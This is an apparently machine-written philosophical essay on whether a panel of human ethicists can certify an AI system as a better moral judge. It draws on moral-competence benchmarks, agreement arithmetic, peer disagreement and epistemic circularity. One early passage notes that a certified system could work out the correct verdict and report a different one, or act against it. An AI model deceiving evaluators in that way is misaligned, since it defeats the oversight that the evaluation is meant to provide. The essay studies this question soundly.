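# Whether a less morally competent judge can certify a more competent one

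## What certifying a moral judge means

Certifying a moral judge means giving justified grounds for believing that one person or system judges moral questions better than another. People have long faced this problem when deciding whether to defer to a friend's conscience. It has become practical because people now ask AI systems for moral advice and developers want autonomous systems to respect moral limits. Evaluators usually compare a system's answers with human ones, which seems a sensible way to catch a system that judges worse than they do, but it is much less clear how this could identify one that judges better.

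Suppose a panel of ethicists gives an AI system 400 dilemmas. The panel has already judged the action in each one "permissible" or "wrong", and the system now does the same. Their verdicts match on 340 dilemmas, an agreement rate of 85%, and differ on 60. In one of the 60, a nurse lies to a grieving family about how a patient died, to spare them. The panel judged the lie wrong, and the system judged it permissible. Here the panel is the judge and the system is the candidate. What may the panel conclude about the system?

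### Four possible conclusions

A check of this kind might establish any of four things:

- that the candidate agrees with the judge, and how often;
- that the candidate is about as reliable as the judge;
- that the candidate is more reliable than the judge overall;
- that the candidate is right in a particular dispute, such as the one about the nurse.

Some arithmetic shows how far apart these are. Assume that each dilemma has one correct verdict, leaving aside that metaethical views differ over what "correct" means. With only two verdicts available, exactly one side is right in each dispute. Let *k* be the number of the 60 disputes in which the candidate is right. The candidate's share of correct verdicts then exceeds the panel's by

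(*k* − (60 − *k*)) / 400 = (2*k* − 60) / 400.

The 340 shared verdicts, right or wrong, don't affect the difference in reliability between judge and candidate. If *k* is 30, the two are equally reliable. If *k* is 45, the candidate is 7.5 percentage points more reliable, yet it is still wrong in 15 disputes, and the nurse's case may be one of them. The gap can never exceed 15 points, because only 60 cases are in dispute. A high agreement rate therefore supports the conclusion that the two are about equally reliable, though they may be equally bad. Whether the candidate is better depends on *k*, and a panel that settles every dispute by its own verdict will set *k* to zero, which is why, the argument goes, a check can only confirm agreement.

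Certifying a moral judge means establishing that it is better overall than the judge certifying it, and that it is right in a particular dispute. The certifying judge can count how often the two agree, and enough agreement implies that they are roughly equally competent.

Reliability here means the share of correct verdicts over a stated range of cases. Epistemologists call someone who is equally likely to be right on a question a peer, and someone more likely to be right a superior. All three terms are relative to the range of cases. A panel of hospital ethicists may be superior to the system on consent to surgery and inferior to it on the treatment of farm animals, so a certificate that left out the range would mean very little. Moral competence is reliability in reaching correct verdicts for good reasons. A candidate that had memorised a perfect answer key would be reliable on the cases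 in the key but still morally incompetent.

Identifying an expert is also a different task from ranking someone above oneself. To identify an expert, a judge only has to place the candidate above some standard, and the judge may be more competent than the candidate, as examiners usually are than the students they pass. To rank the candidate above oneself, the judge has to conclude that the candidate is the more competent of the two. If the panel came to believe that *k* was 45, then in a later dispute about which it knew nothing further, it should expect a three-in-four chance that its own verdict was the mistaken one. Patients accept something like this about drug dosages fairly easily because they seldom have views about dosages, but almost every judge already has views on moral questions.

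Certifying a judge as morally competent would not establish that it is honest or behaves well, because it could work out the correct verdict and report a different one, or report the correct verdict and then act against it. In *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of tests of language models, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) separate the ability to understand moral reasons from the ability to shape behaviour by them, and judge that current models are far better at the first than the second. Definitions of moral competence vary, however. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) define it as the ability to *act* in accordance with moral principles, but they measure the quality of written judgments and reasons. Readers of this literature therefore have to check whether the evidence for a claim of "moral competence" concerns understanding or behaviour.

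### How researchers score moral competence now

Most published tests resemble the panel's. Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 52 (75%) scored models against a reference standard. All but one asked for verdicts, and fewer than half also asked for a justification.

The simplest standard is the majority label. Researchers collect verdicts from many people, or take the votes of an online forum where users judge one another's quarrels, and count a model as right when it gives the most common answer. Kilov and colleagues object that predicting human verdicts is a different task from reasoning well. They compare it to mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce the common belief that division always makes numbers smaller. One might add that a system without that belief would score lower. They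 also cite earlier work in which models reached "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets while making elementary moral errors that people rarely make.

Expert rubrics are meant to do better. The most ambitious example is *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee, Calcott and colleagues, 2025), which is designed to grade the reasoning behind a verdict. In about 59% of its 1,000 scenarios, the model advises a person, such as someone wondering whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In the rest, the model must decide for itself, as when a research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. The scenarios come from two existing collections of dilemmas and from ethics literature, debate cases and news.

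Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the rubrics. About 64% had a doctorate, and the others had a lower degree and relevant professional experience. For each scenario, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria that good reasoning should meet or avoid, and weighted each from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert then reviewed the rubric and could edit or add to it. The 23,018 criteria cover identifying the relevant considerations, weighing them against one another, reasoning clearly, being helpful, and avoiding harmful advice. A response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one should score 100.

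A language model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether a response meets each criterion. To test it, Chiu and colleagues had two experts independently grade the responses of three models to 100 scenarios. The experts agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.75), and the marks of one of them, chosen at random, served as the correct answers for 7,176 decisions. Against those answers, GPT-oss-120b had a macro-F1 score of 76.29%. Macro-F1 averages the scorer's performance on "met" and "not met" so that the more common answer does not dominate, so it is not the share of criteria marked correctly. The score is also the lowest of five calculated for different models and scenario types. GPT-5, a stronger scorer, reached only 77.46% at about eighty times the cost.

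Human moral judgment enters this procedure at every step. The research team and its experts choose the dilemmas, and an expert may decline any that seem harmful. The experts decide which considerations matter and how much, and a colleague with similar training corrects them. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), summarising the project for Scale AI, which took part in it, acknowledge that most of the experts came from Western countries. Even the automated marking is trusted because it agrees with one expert's marks.

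MoReBench is designed to grade reasoning, not verdicts. For 30 scenarios, the team asked one group of experts for analyses of low, medium and high quality, and another group for good analyses that reached the opposite conclusion. The good analyses on the two sides scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. Scoring both sides alike is desirable in a test of reasoning, but it means that a panel could not use a MoReBench score to find out who is right about the nurse.

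The scores can also mislead about reasoning. In the original results, models met over 80% of the criteria on harmful advice but fewer than half of those on weighing considerations. Handoko and colleagues concluded from this that the models are undertrained in moral deliberation. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) disputes that conclusion. MoReBench's experts were instructed to write criteria that reflect what most good responses would include, without tying any criterion to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check the 11,450 criteria in the public half against this rule and rewrite those that broke it, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes. The two models altered 44% of the criteria, and the mean score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

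The true score may not be 89.3, because the revised criteria may simply be easy. After the rewrite, two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B, did about as well as the largest systems. Either the philosophers had demanded too much or the models that revised their criteria relaxed a reasonable standard. Deciding which requires a view about what a good moral analysis must contain. The models that made the revisions were the same kind of system as those being tested, and someone still has to judge their revisions.

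Zhu and Lazar also had models write rubrics. Across 100 scenarios, considerations found only in the models' rubrics outnumbered those found only in the human rubrics by 2.26 to 1. The original scoring gives a model no credit for considerations the experts overlooked, so this finding matters if the additions are good. But nearly half of them concerned framing and practical advice, which Zhu and Lazar concede may not count as substantive moral considerations. GPT-5.4 also helped decide what counted as an addition, and its own rubrics had by far the best ratio. Zhu and Lazar's more general point is harder to dispute: without people doing the same task under the same marking, nobody can tell whether 60% conformity to an expert rubric is below, at or above human level.

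Researchers can also ask people to rate responses. Kilov and colleagues showed 590 online participants pairs of responses to 12 published vignettes, some by language models and some by non-philosophers, and asked which did better at tasks such as picking out the morally important features and reaching a clear conclusion. None of the six models did significantly worse than the human responses on any question, even though the researchers had hand-picked the best human response to each vignette. In a second experiment, they wrote new scenarios with the important features buried among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people at finding them. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking is out of date. The more lasting finding is that the result depends on how a scenario is presented. A rating shows which response the raters think is better, and a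 more competent candidate benefits from it only if the raters can recognise better reasoning when they read it.

### What reviewers say is missing

In 2026 a group led by Julia Haas, with members from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a road-map in *Nature* for evaluating moral competence in language models. Its central distinction is between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026, the news site of one co-author's university). Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, trace the distinction to Chomsky's contrast between a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and the use of it. They also note why good performance is weaker evidence of competence in machines than in people.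 We often explain people's good performance by their competence, but a language model may instead be reproducing patterns from its training data, which the road-map calls the facsimile problem.

To tell the two apart, the road-map proposes unfamiliar questions, each varied one feature at a time. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when it protects a surprise party, whereas the day of the week should make no difference. Models have failed such tests, some by giving opposite answers to the same question when the format changed from multiple choice to a short open reply. The tests still depend on moral judgment, since somebody has to decide that weekdays are irrelevant, but hardly anyone disputes that judgment. The road-map is about whether a model has moral competence at all, which is closer to identifying an expert than to ranking one above oneself. It also treats moral variation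 between cultures as a problem that no test will remove, however clever.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, instead divide the field into two tasks. The first is to predict how a population's judgments on a question are distributed. The second is to derive a verdict from a moral theory's principles, with a valid justification. A model can succeed at either and fail at the other, and they find that existing benchmarks concentrate on the first. They criticise MoReBench for not stating explicitly how a theory's principles apply, so its users cannot tell whether a model misunderstood a norm or misapplied it. They also think its correction for length favours short answers that satisfy the rubric without showing the reasoning. They propose better reference data, in which experts in each ethical tradition record what its principles require.

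Snoswell and colleagues argue that evaluators should ask whether a model's judgments are consistent and fall within reasonable bounds, instead of comparing them with reference answers, because there is often no single correct verdict where reasonable people may disagree. Only 10 of the 69 papers they reviewed tested for reasonableness. They also report that almost every study gives the model a scenario with the morally important features already picked out, so the model doesn't have to identify them.

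The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because the reference data that Kierans and colleagues call for would establish what is correct *according to a theory*, and people may reasonably disagree about the theory. For the same reason, neither proposal would give the panel its certificate. A candidate might apply Kantian principles flawlessly and still be wrong if Kant was wrong. The judge and the candidate can also both meet standards of consistency and reasonableness and still disagree about the nurse.

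## The argument that a check only confirms agreement

If the panel of ethicists settles all 60 disputes by its own verdict, no candidate can do better than tie with it. Sceptics about moral certification can generalise from this in five steps:

1. A judge can assess moral verdicts only by its own moral judgment.
2. Whenever a candidate's verdict departs from the judge's, the judge must therefore count it as the candidate's error.
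3. So no candidate can score above the judge.
4. A judge has no grounds for ranking a candidate above itself except a higher score.
5. So no judge can certify a candidate as more competent than itself.

In the case of the nurse who lied to the grieving family, the panel can look up facts such as how the patient died and what the family asked. But whether sparing them justified a lie isn't in any record, so the panel has to think the case through again. If it still finds the lie wrong, it can't coherently add that the system is correct to call the lie permissible.

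The panel may well believe that some of its 400 verdicts are mistaken, as most authors believe that their books contain errors. But this doesn't help much, because until the panel can identify the mistaken verdicts, it can't give the system credit for getting those cases right.

### From Plato's doctor to the credentials problem

Plato's *Charmides* contains a version of the first step. Critias defines temperance as knowledge of itself and of all other kinds of knowledge. Someone who had it should be able to tell people who know something from people who only claim to. Socrates asks (170–171) how the temperate person would find out whether a man is a doctor. He would have to examine the man on health and disease, and check whether what he says is true and what he does is right. Only someone who knows medicine can check that, so temperance alone would not expose a quack. According to Shells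 and Pebbles' *A Science of Science?* (2016), a commentary on the dialogue, Critias still hopes that a state ruled by temperance would make fewer mistakes, but that hope depends on picking out the real experts. The principle is also awkward for Socrates, who claimed no moral knowledge but spent his life examining people who thought they had some.

Modern philosophers have applied the problem to morality. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, lists several who argue that moral experts are hard to find for reasons of this kind, including LaBarge in *Socrates and the Recognition of Experts* (1997). Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce, in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, attribute to LaBarge's later work the view that moral truths are out of ordinary people's reach, so they can't identify moral experts even if there are any.

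Medicine is a poor example for Plato's purpose, though, because laymen can see whether patients recover. Someone who knows nothing about disease can still compare two doctors by how their patients fare, at least if the patients were about equally ill. Plato's principle is more convincing for subjects without such visible results.

Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that people who need moral advice can't identify the experts who could give it. He called this the credentials problem, and Nguyen sets it out in detail. Cholbi grants that moral experts, people who very reliably give correct moral advice, may exist, and that other experts can identify them. But a moral expert produces sound advice and good actions, and recognising either takes moral discernment, and anyone who has it doesn't need the advice. Asking for the expert's reasons doesn't help, because impostors also give reasons, and telling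 good reasons from bad takes the same discernment.

The usual substitutes for discernment are track record, qualifications, reputation and the consensus of other experts. Bina and colleagues point out that these work badly for moral expertise because they presuppose agreement on how to measure reliability. For instance, *MoReBench*'s reliance on experts in moral philosophy is reassuring only to someone who already thinks that philosophical training improves moral judgment. Bina and colleagues cite a survey of more than 4,000 philosophers in which almost half credited philosophers with both better analytical skills and better knowledge of what is right to do, but this is little independent evidence because the philosophers were assessing their own profession.

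Nguyen closes a gap in Cholbi's argument. He calls a field *obvious* if an ordinary adult can recognise when its results are successful. Car repair is an example, since anyone can tell whether a mechanic has got a car to start. Other fields are *subtle*, such as particle physics, where outsiders can't assess a physicist's claims. But nuclear engineers rely on those claims, and anyone can see whether a reactor works, so outsiders can trust the physicists by way of the engineers. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it is subtle and also *isolated*, meaning that it has no link of this kind to an obvious field. Only experts in such a field can evaluate its other experts.

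Nguyen thinks morality is one of the likeliest islands. An immoral person wouldn't recognise a good recommendation as good, and no non-moral field seems to depend on the results of moral inquiry the way reactor design depends on physics. He presents this as plausible and says he isn't arguing for it at length. He also allows that there may be no perfect islands, only fields that are more isolated than others. The first step of the sceptical argument needs morality to be an island or nearly one, so it rests on a claim that its most careful proponent mostly leaves undefended.

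### Most judges are partial experts

Cholbi's argument divides everyone into complete novices, who can't identify an expert, and experts, who don't need one. Nguyen objects that this leaves out nearly everybody. He is a trained musician and regularly asks other musicians which albums to buy or who gives the best singing lessons. Similarly, hardly anyone regards themselves as a complete novice in morality. The typical person who asks for moral advice is a partial expert, who needs some help but has some ability to assess the answer.

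Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, repeats that experts don't need to trust other experts. Two quantum physicists who disagree can each check the other's claims, so neither has to take anything on trust. He considers a lawyer who hires another lawyer because self-interest would cloud her judgment in her own case, and replies that on this occasion she counts as a non-expert. But she still knows plenty of law and can use it to choose her counsel. If non-experts can be like her, they aren't helpless, and the credentials problem doesn't arise for them.

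Two other remarks in the same paper support the same conclusion. Together, they describe a population of partial experts. Cholbi thinks that basic moral knowledge is widespread, since few people are unaware that there is a presumption against deceiving or injuring others. He also thinks that moral expertise can be specific to one area, such as war or corporate accounting, and that an expert in one area may be no better than average in others.

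Nguyen gives several examples of how partial experts use one another. In one, a teacher has to decide at once whether to report a student for plagiarism. Her friend Samantha nearly always reaches the same conclusions she does, but takes moments where the teacher would need a month. The teacher defers to Samantha, and seems right to do so. In another, a man who judges most moral questions well knows that he is prone to mistakes about racial sensitivity. His friend Jed has shown good judgment wherever the man can assess it. When Jed objects to his idea for a Halloween costume, the man doesn't see the problem, but he trusts Jed and wears a different one.

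The panel could reason about its system as this man reasons about Jed. A panel of hospital ethicists, for example, might find the system sound on consent to surgery and suspect that their own views about farm animals are parochial. They might then give some weight to the system's views about farm animals. This inference depends on the assumption that competence in one area of morality goes with competence in another, which Nguyen supports by noting that the example of Jed seems plausible. The assumption may be less safe for a language model than for a friend, because models have given opposite answers to the same question when only the answer format changed.

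Partial expertise defeats Cholbi's conclusion that nobody who needs a moral expert could find one. It is a weaker objection to the five-step argument, which doesn't assume that the judge is a novice. A judge may be good enough to tell a fool from a competent adviser and still have no way to recognise an adviser more competent than itself. The teacher, for example, thinks Samantha is faster than she is but expects that they would agree in the end, so she hasn't ranked Samantha's verdicts above her own considered ones.

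### The agreement problem

Nguyen calls this further difficulty the agreement problem, and he states it almost exactly as the third step of the argument does. If I rate other people by how well their verdicts and reasoning match mine, then on a cognitive island I could "judge somebody to be an epistemic peer, but never an epistemic superior". Other people's opinions would be useful to me only on questions where I had none of my own. If I already had an opinion, an adviser's agreement would add nothing, because I had counted them as an expert for agreeing with me, and if they disagreed, I would rate them lower.

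The claim about advisers who agree is too strong. If someone reaches my verdict without having learned it from me or my sources, their agreement is some evidence for it. Nguyen denies that agreement is the only measure we have, and describes people who come to recognise a friend or teacher as their superior by other means. But the agreement problem accurately describes what happens when a judge relies on agreement alone, as some simple arithmetic shows.

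Assume again that each dilemma has one correct verdict out of two. The judge is right with probability *p* and the candidate with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, so that once the right answer is fixed, a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. They agree if both are right, or if both are wrong, because with two options two mistaken judges must give the same answer. The expected agreement rate is therefore

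*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

For a judge who is right 80% of the time, this equals 0.2 + 0.6*q*. The table gives the result for several candidates, including two whose errors are not independent of the judge's.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Expected agreement with a judge of accuracy 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| As accurate as the judge, with independent errors | 0.80 | 0.68 |
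| More accurate, with independent errors | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Flawless | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Copy of the judge that corrects a quarter of its mistakes | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Exact copy of the judge | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A judge that chose by agreement would prefer an exact copy of itself to a flawless candidate, by 1.00 to 0.80. It would also prefer the exact copy to the improved one. The improved copy is five percentage points better but scores five points lower on agreement, because a correction lowers the score as much as a mistake does.

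In the rows with independent errors, the candidates are ranked correctly, with the flawless one at the top. The partial expert has this advantage because the formula, which can be rewritten as (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*q*, rises with the candidate's accuracy as long as the judge does better than chance. Cholbi's complete novice has a *p* of 0.5 and agrees with every such candidate half the time, however accurate the candidate is. A judge who is usually wrong does worse than the novice. With a *p* of 0.3, it would agree with a flawless candidate in 30% of cases and with one that was always wrong in 70%. On Nguyen's account, this is how people with a badly distorted moral outlook come to choose advisers who distort it further.

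So agreement is a usable guide to accuracy among candidates whose errors are independent of the judge's, but it misleads when some of them share the judge's mistakes. Shared mistakes are likely in practice, because some dilemmas are hard for everyone, and a language model trained on the writings of the panel's own culture may have picked up that culture's errors along with its insights. An agreement rate higher than the panel's own accuracy shows that the system shares some of its mistakes. For example, if the panel is right about 320 of its 400 dilemmas, a system that matches it on 340 must have repeated at least 20 of its mistakes. But the panel doesn't know that it is right about only 320, and the more impressed it is by the match, the less reason it will see to suspect shared mistakes.

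### Rating the candidate from neutral ground

A judge might try to avoid favouring itself by setting aside its disputed views and rating the candidate on other grounds. Work on the epistemology of disagreement suggests that in ethics there may be no other grounds left.

Elga (2007) holds in *Reflection and Disagreement* that when an adviser disagrees with us, we should go by how likely we thought each side was to be right before we worked through the question. If we worked through it long ago, we should go by what we believe once we set aside our reasoning about it. This is easy enough in arithmetic. When two friends get different answers to 5,243,324 × 922, each can consider the other's training and past record without assuming an answer to this particular problem.

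Ann and Beth stand at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Ann can set aside her reasoning about abortion and still expect Beth to be wrong about it. The two have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may sometimes let a dying infant go untreated, and how much weight ethics should give to rights, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong on most of these questions.

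Elga considers the objection that Ann isn't entitled to this and should set aside the whole cluster of connected issues. He replies that doing so would remove so much of her ethical outlook that there would be no fact about what she thought of Beth's moral reliability. She couldn't rely instead on her opinion of Beth's ability in mathematics, etiquette or film criticism, because she would need a view about which of these abilities go with good moral judgment, and that view is part of the outlook she has set aside.

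Elga uses the case to defend his theory against the charge that it would make us suspend judgment on everything controversial. But the case is a problem for certification, because Ann couldn't discover that Beth was the better judge even if Beth was. If Ann keeps her moral views, she must rate Beth below herself, and if she gives them up, she can't rate Beth at all.

Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, argues that the deeper a disagreement goes, the weaker our grounds for thinking that the other person is our peer. She starts from a principle called Independence, which forbids us to rely on the disputed belief, or on our reasoning for it, when we rate someone who disagrees with us. The principle stops us from dismissing opponents on the ground that they are wrong, but Vavova observes that it also takes away the evidence we would need to rate them favourably. If all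 we knew about two strangers was that their worldviews differed radically, we would have no idea whether they were equally likely to be right about anything.

Philosophers disagree about what a judge in that position should do. Nathan King, whose argument Vavova discusses, thinks that if I can't tell whether I am better placed than my opponent, my belief is at least partly undermined. Vavova answers that this would undermine far too much, since I would have no neutral ground on which to defend any of my beliefs against someone who disputed all of them. She thinks I must revise my belief only if I have good independent reason to think the other person is at least as likely to be right. This disagreement matters for how confident Ann should be about abortion but makes no difference to the certificate, because a judge who has merely become unsure of itself has not learned that the candidate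 is better.

The panel is better off than Ann, since it agrees with its system on 340 dilemmas and so has plenty of common ground for assessing the rest. Elga accepts that people who share much of their outlook can count each other as peers, or nearly so, and his theory allows for advisers whom we regard as superiors. But he doesn't explain how to arrive at such a rating, a question he leaves aside as too large and too dependent on the subject matter. A candidate only slightly better than the panel would probably resemble a friend it seldom disagrees with, but one that had recognized a basic mistake in the panel's outlook would look more like Beth.

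Kieran Setiya, in *Knowing Right from Wrong*, thinks that a judge doesn't need neutral ground. He imagines meeting a stranger who agrees with us about everything outside ethics but believes, for example, that we should be utterly selfish. If the stranger counted as our peer and the usual theories of disagreement were correct, we would have to become agnostic about selfishness. Setiya responds, in a line Vavova quotes, that "We should not defer to moral monsters but condemn them". Vavova agrees, but because we had no grounds for thinking the stranger our peer.

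In a review of Setiya's *Knowing Right from Wrong*, Kurth (2013) explains the theory behind Setiya's response. On this theory, the evidence for an ethical belief ultimately consists of the non-ethical facts that make it true. If the nurse's lie was wrong, facts about what she said and to whom made it wrong, and those same facts are the evidence that it was wrong. Justification in ethics is thus "biased toward the truth", meaning that in a fundamental moral dispute, the evidence supports only the side that is right. People on that side may also treat the truth of their ethical beliefs as evidence of their own reliability.

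The philosopher Sharon Street compares this last move to claiming to have won a lottery because one holds a ticket. Setiya replies that the claim to reliability doesn't beg the question, because it rests on the non-ethical facts and not on the beliefs alone. Kurth objects that the principles connecting the facts to the verdicts also need justification, and that Setiya's account of how they get it leaves too much unexplained.

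Even if Setiya is right, his theory only permits a judge to mark a candidate down for departing from the truth, not for disagreeing with the judge. If a panel is wrong in 45 of its 60 disputes with the system, the facts support the system in those 45 cases, and the panel has no justification for counting its answers as errors. The facts of each case may even give the panel evidence that the system is the better judge. But the panel has misread that evidence, and is likely to misread it again if it relies on the same moral judgment. Certifying the system requires giving grounds, so the panel can't certify it on the basis of evidence it doesn't recognise.

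### Which step to reject

Setiya's theory already gives a reason to doubt the second step, that every departure counts as the candidate's error. Elga argues against it more directly. Two friends who consider each other equally good judges watch a long series of horse races without learning the official results. Suppose that whenever they disagree about the winner, one of them is 70% confident that he is right. After enough races he will be almost certain that he has the better record, and so that he is the better judge, although he has only compared his verdicts with hers. Elga rightly calls this absurd.

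If the panel did the same over its 60 disputes, treating each as an independent 70% chance, it would expect to be right in 42 of them. It would be more than 99% confident that it had beaten the system overall, without having learned any of the correct answers. The second step of the sceptical argument uses the same procedure but raises the confidence from 70% to 100%.

Elga's reasoning also applies in the other direction. If the panel began by regarding the system as its equal, it would be just as absurd for the panel to assume in each dispute that it was probably mistaken, then conclude after 60 disputes that the system was superior. Comparing verdicts alone gives the panel no reason to revise its view of the system in either direction. Ann's case is different because she already has what she considers a reason to expect errors from Beth.

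A sceptic who gives up the second step can therefore fall back on a more cautious claim, that comparing verdicts doesn't tell the judge who is right when the two differ. This no longer implies that a better candidate will seem worse. It still leads to the same conclusion, that the judge can't certify a superior, if the judge has nothing else to go on. Replies to the argument have to supply something else, and they part company with it at different points:

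- Some philosophers say that we check every source of belief in a circle. They can accept that a judge must use its own moral judgment, and deny that it must therefore count every departure as the candidate's error. People discover that their eyesight is poor by looking at things.
- Others say that we can recognise better reasoning than we could have produced. They also reject the second step, because a judge who hears the candidate's reasons may conclude that the error was its own.
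- Those who study patterns of agreement reject the fourth step, which makes a higher score the only possible evidence. When there are several judges, who agrees with whom may carry information about accuracy that no single score contains.
- Those who propose tests that bypass the disputed judgments reject the first step, or at least its claim to cover all the evidence about a candidate. If a system condemns the nurse's lie in a multiple-choice test and permits it in a short written answer, it has made a mistake somewhere, and the panel can see this without settling whether the lie was wrong.

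## The reply that every source is checked in a circle

We accept the results of an eye test even though the patient takes it with her own eyes. If relying on moral judgment to check moral judgment made it impossible to certify a better judge, we would also have no good reason to trust perception, memory or reasoning, because checking them also relies on them.

### Alston's defence of the circle

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked whether we can justify our belief that the senses are reliable, meaning that they mostly give us true beliefs in the situations we normally meet. The simplest way is to look at their track record:

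1. Collect a large sample of beliefs that people formed by perception, such as the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window.
2. Find out whether each belief was true.
3. If nearly all of them were, conclude that perception is reliable.

The second step is the problem, because the obvious way to find out about the goldfinch is to look. A camera doesn't help, since somebody has to look at the photograph. Alston even imagines an ecology so advanced that it could work out where a goldfinch must have been, as astronomers worked out Neptune's position before anyone had seen it, but that science would rest on observations too. Other arguments for trusting the senses have the same problem. We know that perception helps us predict events because we see the predictions come true, and we know that different observers agree because we hear what they say.

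Alston calls this epistemic circularity. Anyone who accepts the premises of an argument that perception is reliable is already relying on perception in practice. The argument still isn't circular in the way that "p, therefore p" is, because its conclusion isn't one of its premises.

Alston nevertheless thinks that the track-record argument can justify its conclusion. In his view, if it looks to someone as though there is a tree in front of her, and she has no strong reason to think otherwise, she is justified in believing that there is a tree. She doesn't also need a justified belief that her eyes are reliable. The premises of the argument can therefore be justified before its conclusion is, and can then justify it. Alston defends this view with a regress argument. Suppose that the appearance of a tree weren't enough without a justified belief that such appearances are reliable. Then it is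 hard to see why the appearance and that belief together would be enough, without a further justified belief that the combination is reliable. We have to stop requiring further beliefs somewhere, and Alston sees no reason not to stop at the appearance alone.

Alston also says that the argument can't persuade anyone who truly doubts the senses, because such a person will doubt its premises too. It can reassure someone who trusts her senses in practice but wonders whether she has good reason to. He adds that we can defend any particular belief as firmly as we like, but not all our beliefs at once, because someone who insists on defending every premise she uses will soon have to rely on the claim she set out to defend.

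This defence isn't specific to the senses. If the nurse's lie strikes the panel as wrong, and the panel has no strong reason to think otherwise, a parallel principle would justify it in believing that the lie was wrong, without first proving that its moral judgment is reliable. This is a fair answer to a sceptic who demands such proof before the panel judges anything.

But people could defend any practice this way, however disreputable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes a later book, *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993), in which Alston admits that a believer in crystal balls could equally say that *if* the ball is reliable, its track record can show that it is. He says this offers "a stone instead of bread", since people ask about reliability in order to tell trustworthy sources from the rest. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* finds further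 limits to these arguments and concludes that accepting them has more serious drawbacks than even Alston thought.

### A petrol gauge that can't fail its test

Jonathan Vogel (2000) gave the difficulty its best-known form. Roxanne's car has a reliable petrol gauge, but she has never checked whether it is reliable. In Titelbaum's version, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, she has no justification for believing that it is reliable or that it isn't. When the gauge reads "full", she believes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full, and she concludes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this on many days, she notes that the gauge has been right every time and concludes that it is reliable.

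On a simple reliabilist theory, which counts a belief as justified if a reliable process produced it, Roxanne has done nothing wrong. The gauge is in fact reliable, and so are her eyes and her inductive reasoning from a good record to a general conclusion. Vogel thinks she can't learn anything about the gauge this way, and concludes that the theory is mistaken.

Stewart Cohen (2002) argued that the problem extends well beyond reliabilism. In his view, any theory makes knowledge of reliability too easy if it allows a source to give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. Alston's theory allows this. But if we forbid it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we end up knowing nothing. Before learning anything from a source, we would have to establish its reliability through another source that we already knew to be reliable, and because we have only a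 few sources, we would soon come back to one we had already used. A critic who says that the panel must prove its moral judgment sound before using it is applying this rule, which would also forbid the panel to rely on its eyesight.

A simpler explanation of Roxanne's mistake is that her procedure would have given the gauge a perfect record even if the needle had been stuck. Titelbaum objects to what he calls no-lose investigations, which can justify a claim but cannot undermine it. In *Against epistemic circularity*, Bondy and Delaplante (2011) make a similar point about someone who sniffs milk while their nose is blocked by a cold. The milk wouldn't smell sour to them even if it were, so the lack of a sour smell is no evidence that the milk is good.

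Probability theory gives the same answer. Suppose Roxanne starts out 50% confident that the gauge is reliable. Reliable and unreliable gauges are both certain to pass her test, so she should still be at 50% however often she repeats it. Now suppose she measures the petrol with a dipstick, which a reliable gauge would match 95% of the time and an unreliable one 25%. A single match should raise her confidence to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.25), or about 79%, and a second independent match to about 94%. The dipstick is informative because the gauge could have failed to match it.

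A panel that grades its verdicts against those same verdicts is in Roxanne's position. It would get full marks whatever its verdicts were, so its higher score is no evidence that it is better than the system.

Perception is better off than this, even though we use perception to check it. A second look can contradict the first, and a stick that looks bent in water feels straight. Alvin Goldman has argued that if vision erred at random, it would give us many inconsistent beliefs and we would stop thinking it reliable. But we might never find out if it always erred in the same way.

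Some circular checks can count against the source, and several philosophers think these deserve more weight than Roxanne's. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* calls it dogmatic to believe a witness is reliable solely because he says so, but defends critically using a rich body of his testimony to judge how reliable he is. Unlike a bare "I am reliable", a long account of an evening can contradict itself. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) also opposes a blanket ban on circular checks, and argues that fairly modest restrictions are enough to block the argument against reliabilism.

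The panel's 400 verdicts are a rich body of testimony in this sense. If the panel condemned the nurse's lie, allowed a doctor to tell the same lie for the same reason, and can see no relevant difference between the two cases, it has found an error of its own using only its own judgment.

### When the source is already in doubt

Michael Bergmann (2004) distinguishes good circles from bad ones in another way. He holds that circular support for a source is benign unless somebody has reason to doubt the source, in which case it is malignant. Bondy and Delaplante quote his example of a juror who doubts whether a witness called Hank is trustworthy. A second juror mentions overhearing Hank say that he is trustworthy, and the first declares the matter settled. But the first juror's doubts had already taken away his reason to believe anything Hank said, including Hank's claim to be trustworthy.

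Bergmann uses "doubt" to mean serious doubt, enough to make a person suspend judgment about the source or disbelieve it. He also counts a circle as malignant if the person *should* have such doubts but doesn't, so a panel can't keep its circle benign by being complacent.

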